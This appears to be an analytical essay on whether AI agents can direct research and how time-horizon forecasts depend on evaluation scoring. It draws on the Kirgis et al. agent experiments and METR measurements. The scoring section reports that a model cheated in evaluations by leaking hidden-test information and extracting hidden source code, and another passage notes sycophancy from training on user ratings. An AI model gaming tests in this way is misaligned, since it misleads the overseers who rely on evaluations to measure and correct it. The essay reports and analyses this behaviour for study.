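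Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research without a fixed score to improve. They used the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so agents could not find the answers online. The original researchers could judge the agents' work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a tabular model's input differs from its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. It could start subagents, rent graphics cards and send drafts to AI reviewers.

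The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but that the agents dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

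The team then repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and the result had most of the same weaknesses. The repeated weaknesses make it less likely that the original software caused the failures.

The evidence is still thin. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach. The lead researchers are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, although they published the reviews and logs for others to check, except logs tied to the still-unpublished paper. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up weak negative results. Stronger models have since become available.

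The result matters for the fast view only to the extent that AI progress depends on this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that companies may improve models largely by optimising measurable targets, in which case agents could speed up progress without being able to write a good paper. Their study is therefore compatible with METR's, which found faster progress on well-defined tasks at a company where people still direct the research. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could not direct research themselves.

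### Transfer, better judges and data from deployment

One reply to Reed and Patel is that practice in checkable fields also improves other skills. The experiments described earlier partly support this. Absolute Zero's programming tasks improved mathematics, but mathematical practice in the spy game made stories worse, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero remained poor at following open-ended instructions despite its gains in mathematics. Practice therefore seems to improve related skills but does not reliably improve others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more indirect route, in which a narrow system discovers a much more efficient learning algorithm that helps in every field.

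Another reply is that model judges will improve until they provide a usable signal for open-ended tasks. Kirgis and colleagues describe a "generator-verifier gap" in their system, where the built-in AI reviewer raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts and never accepted the agents' papers in 15 rounds of revision. A judge that reliably recognises good research could provide the signal for reinforcement learning.

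The experiment cannot show that this judge can tell good papers from poor ones. All the drafts came from two poor papers, so a judge that rejected everything would have produced the same record. The reviewer also tended to return "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

Human peer review is also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Averaging the verdicts of many human reviewers would give a less noisy reward, but it would be expensive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found in November 2026 that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

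People who reply that the data will come from deployment accept much of Reed's argument but dispute how long the process will take. Millions of people already use AI models, and Patel repeats a suggestion from Millidge that agents could learn in many different jobs and return what they have learned to a central model. Large numbers would also reduce the noise that made individual results useless in the Kenyan experiment. With 640 firms, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 0.11 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of firms, so an effect of 0.05 would be just distinguishable from zero with about 3,100 firms, and the interval would extend about 0.003 either side with a million.

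A company with a million business users could randomly assign them two versions of an assistant and learn which helps more on average. But it could not tell which of five replies was best for a particular business owner, and it would need users to share their financial accounts. It would also have to wait months for each result, so it could run the training loop a few times a year at most. User ratings arrive immediately, but training on them would risk making the assistant sycophantic, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

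Patel expects deployment to bring diminishing returns. He thinks the first thousand agents doing consulting work would learn a great deal, while the millionth would rarely see anything new. He also notes that earlier supposed advantages, including user data and synthetic data, have not let one company pull away from its competitors. Both points are reasons to doubt that one company will suddenly leap ahead, but they are compatible with steady improvement across the industry.

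### How forecasts depend on scoring

Forecasters also need an evaluation signal, because they have to measure capability before they can extrapolate it. Their measurements have similar problems to training rewards. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts.

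| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling, so the scoring rule alone could move a forecast by that much. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

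None of the scoring rules is obviously right. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes rewards a skill that users don't want. Discarding them removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has only 31 tasks, out of 228, that take people eight hours or longer.

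The scale also affects extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The new estimates show that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling of horizons across the easier range is weak evidence that they will double as quickly beyond it.

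Time horizons measured on checkable tasks may not apply to ordinary work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do not, because test designers favour tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of real tasks that its models could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. This evidence is also biased, since staff choose which tasks to give to a model and may choose harder ones as it improves.

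METR has been adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. For the self-training loop to run without people on open-ended work, models would have to design good evaluations, because the quality of the evaluation determines what the next model learns.
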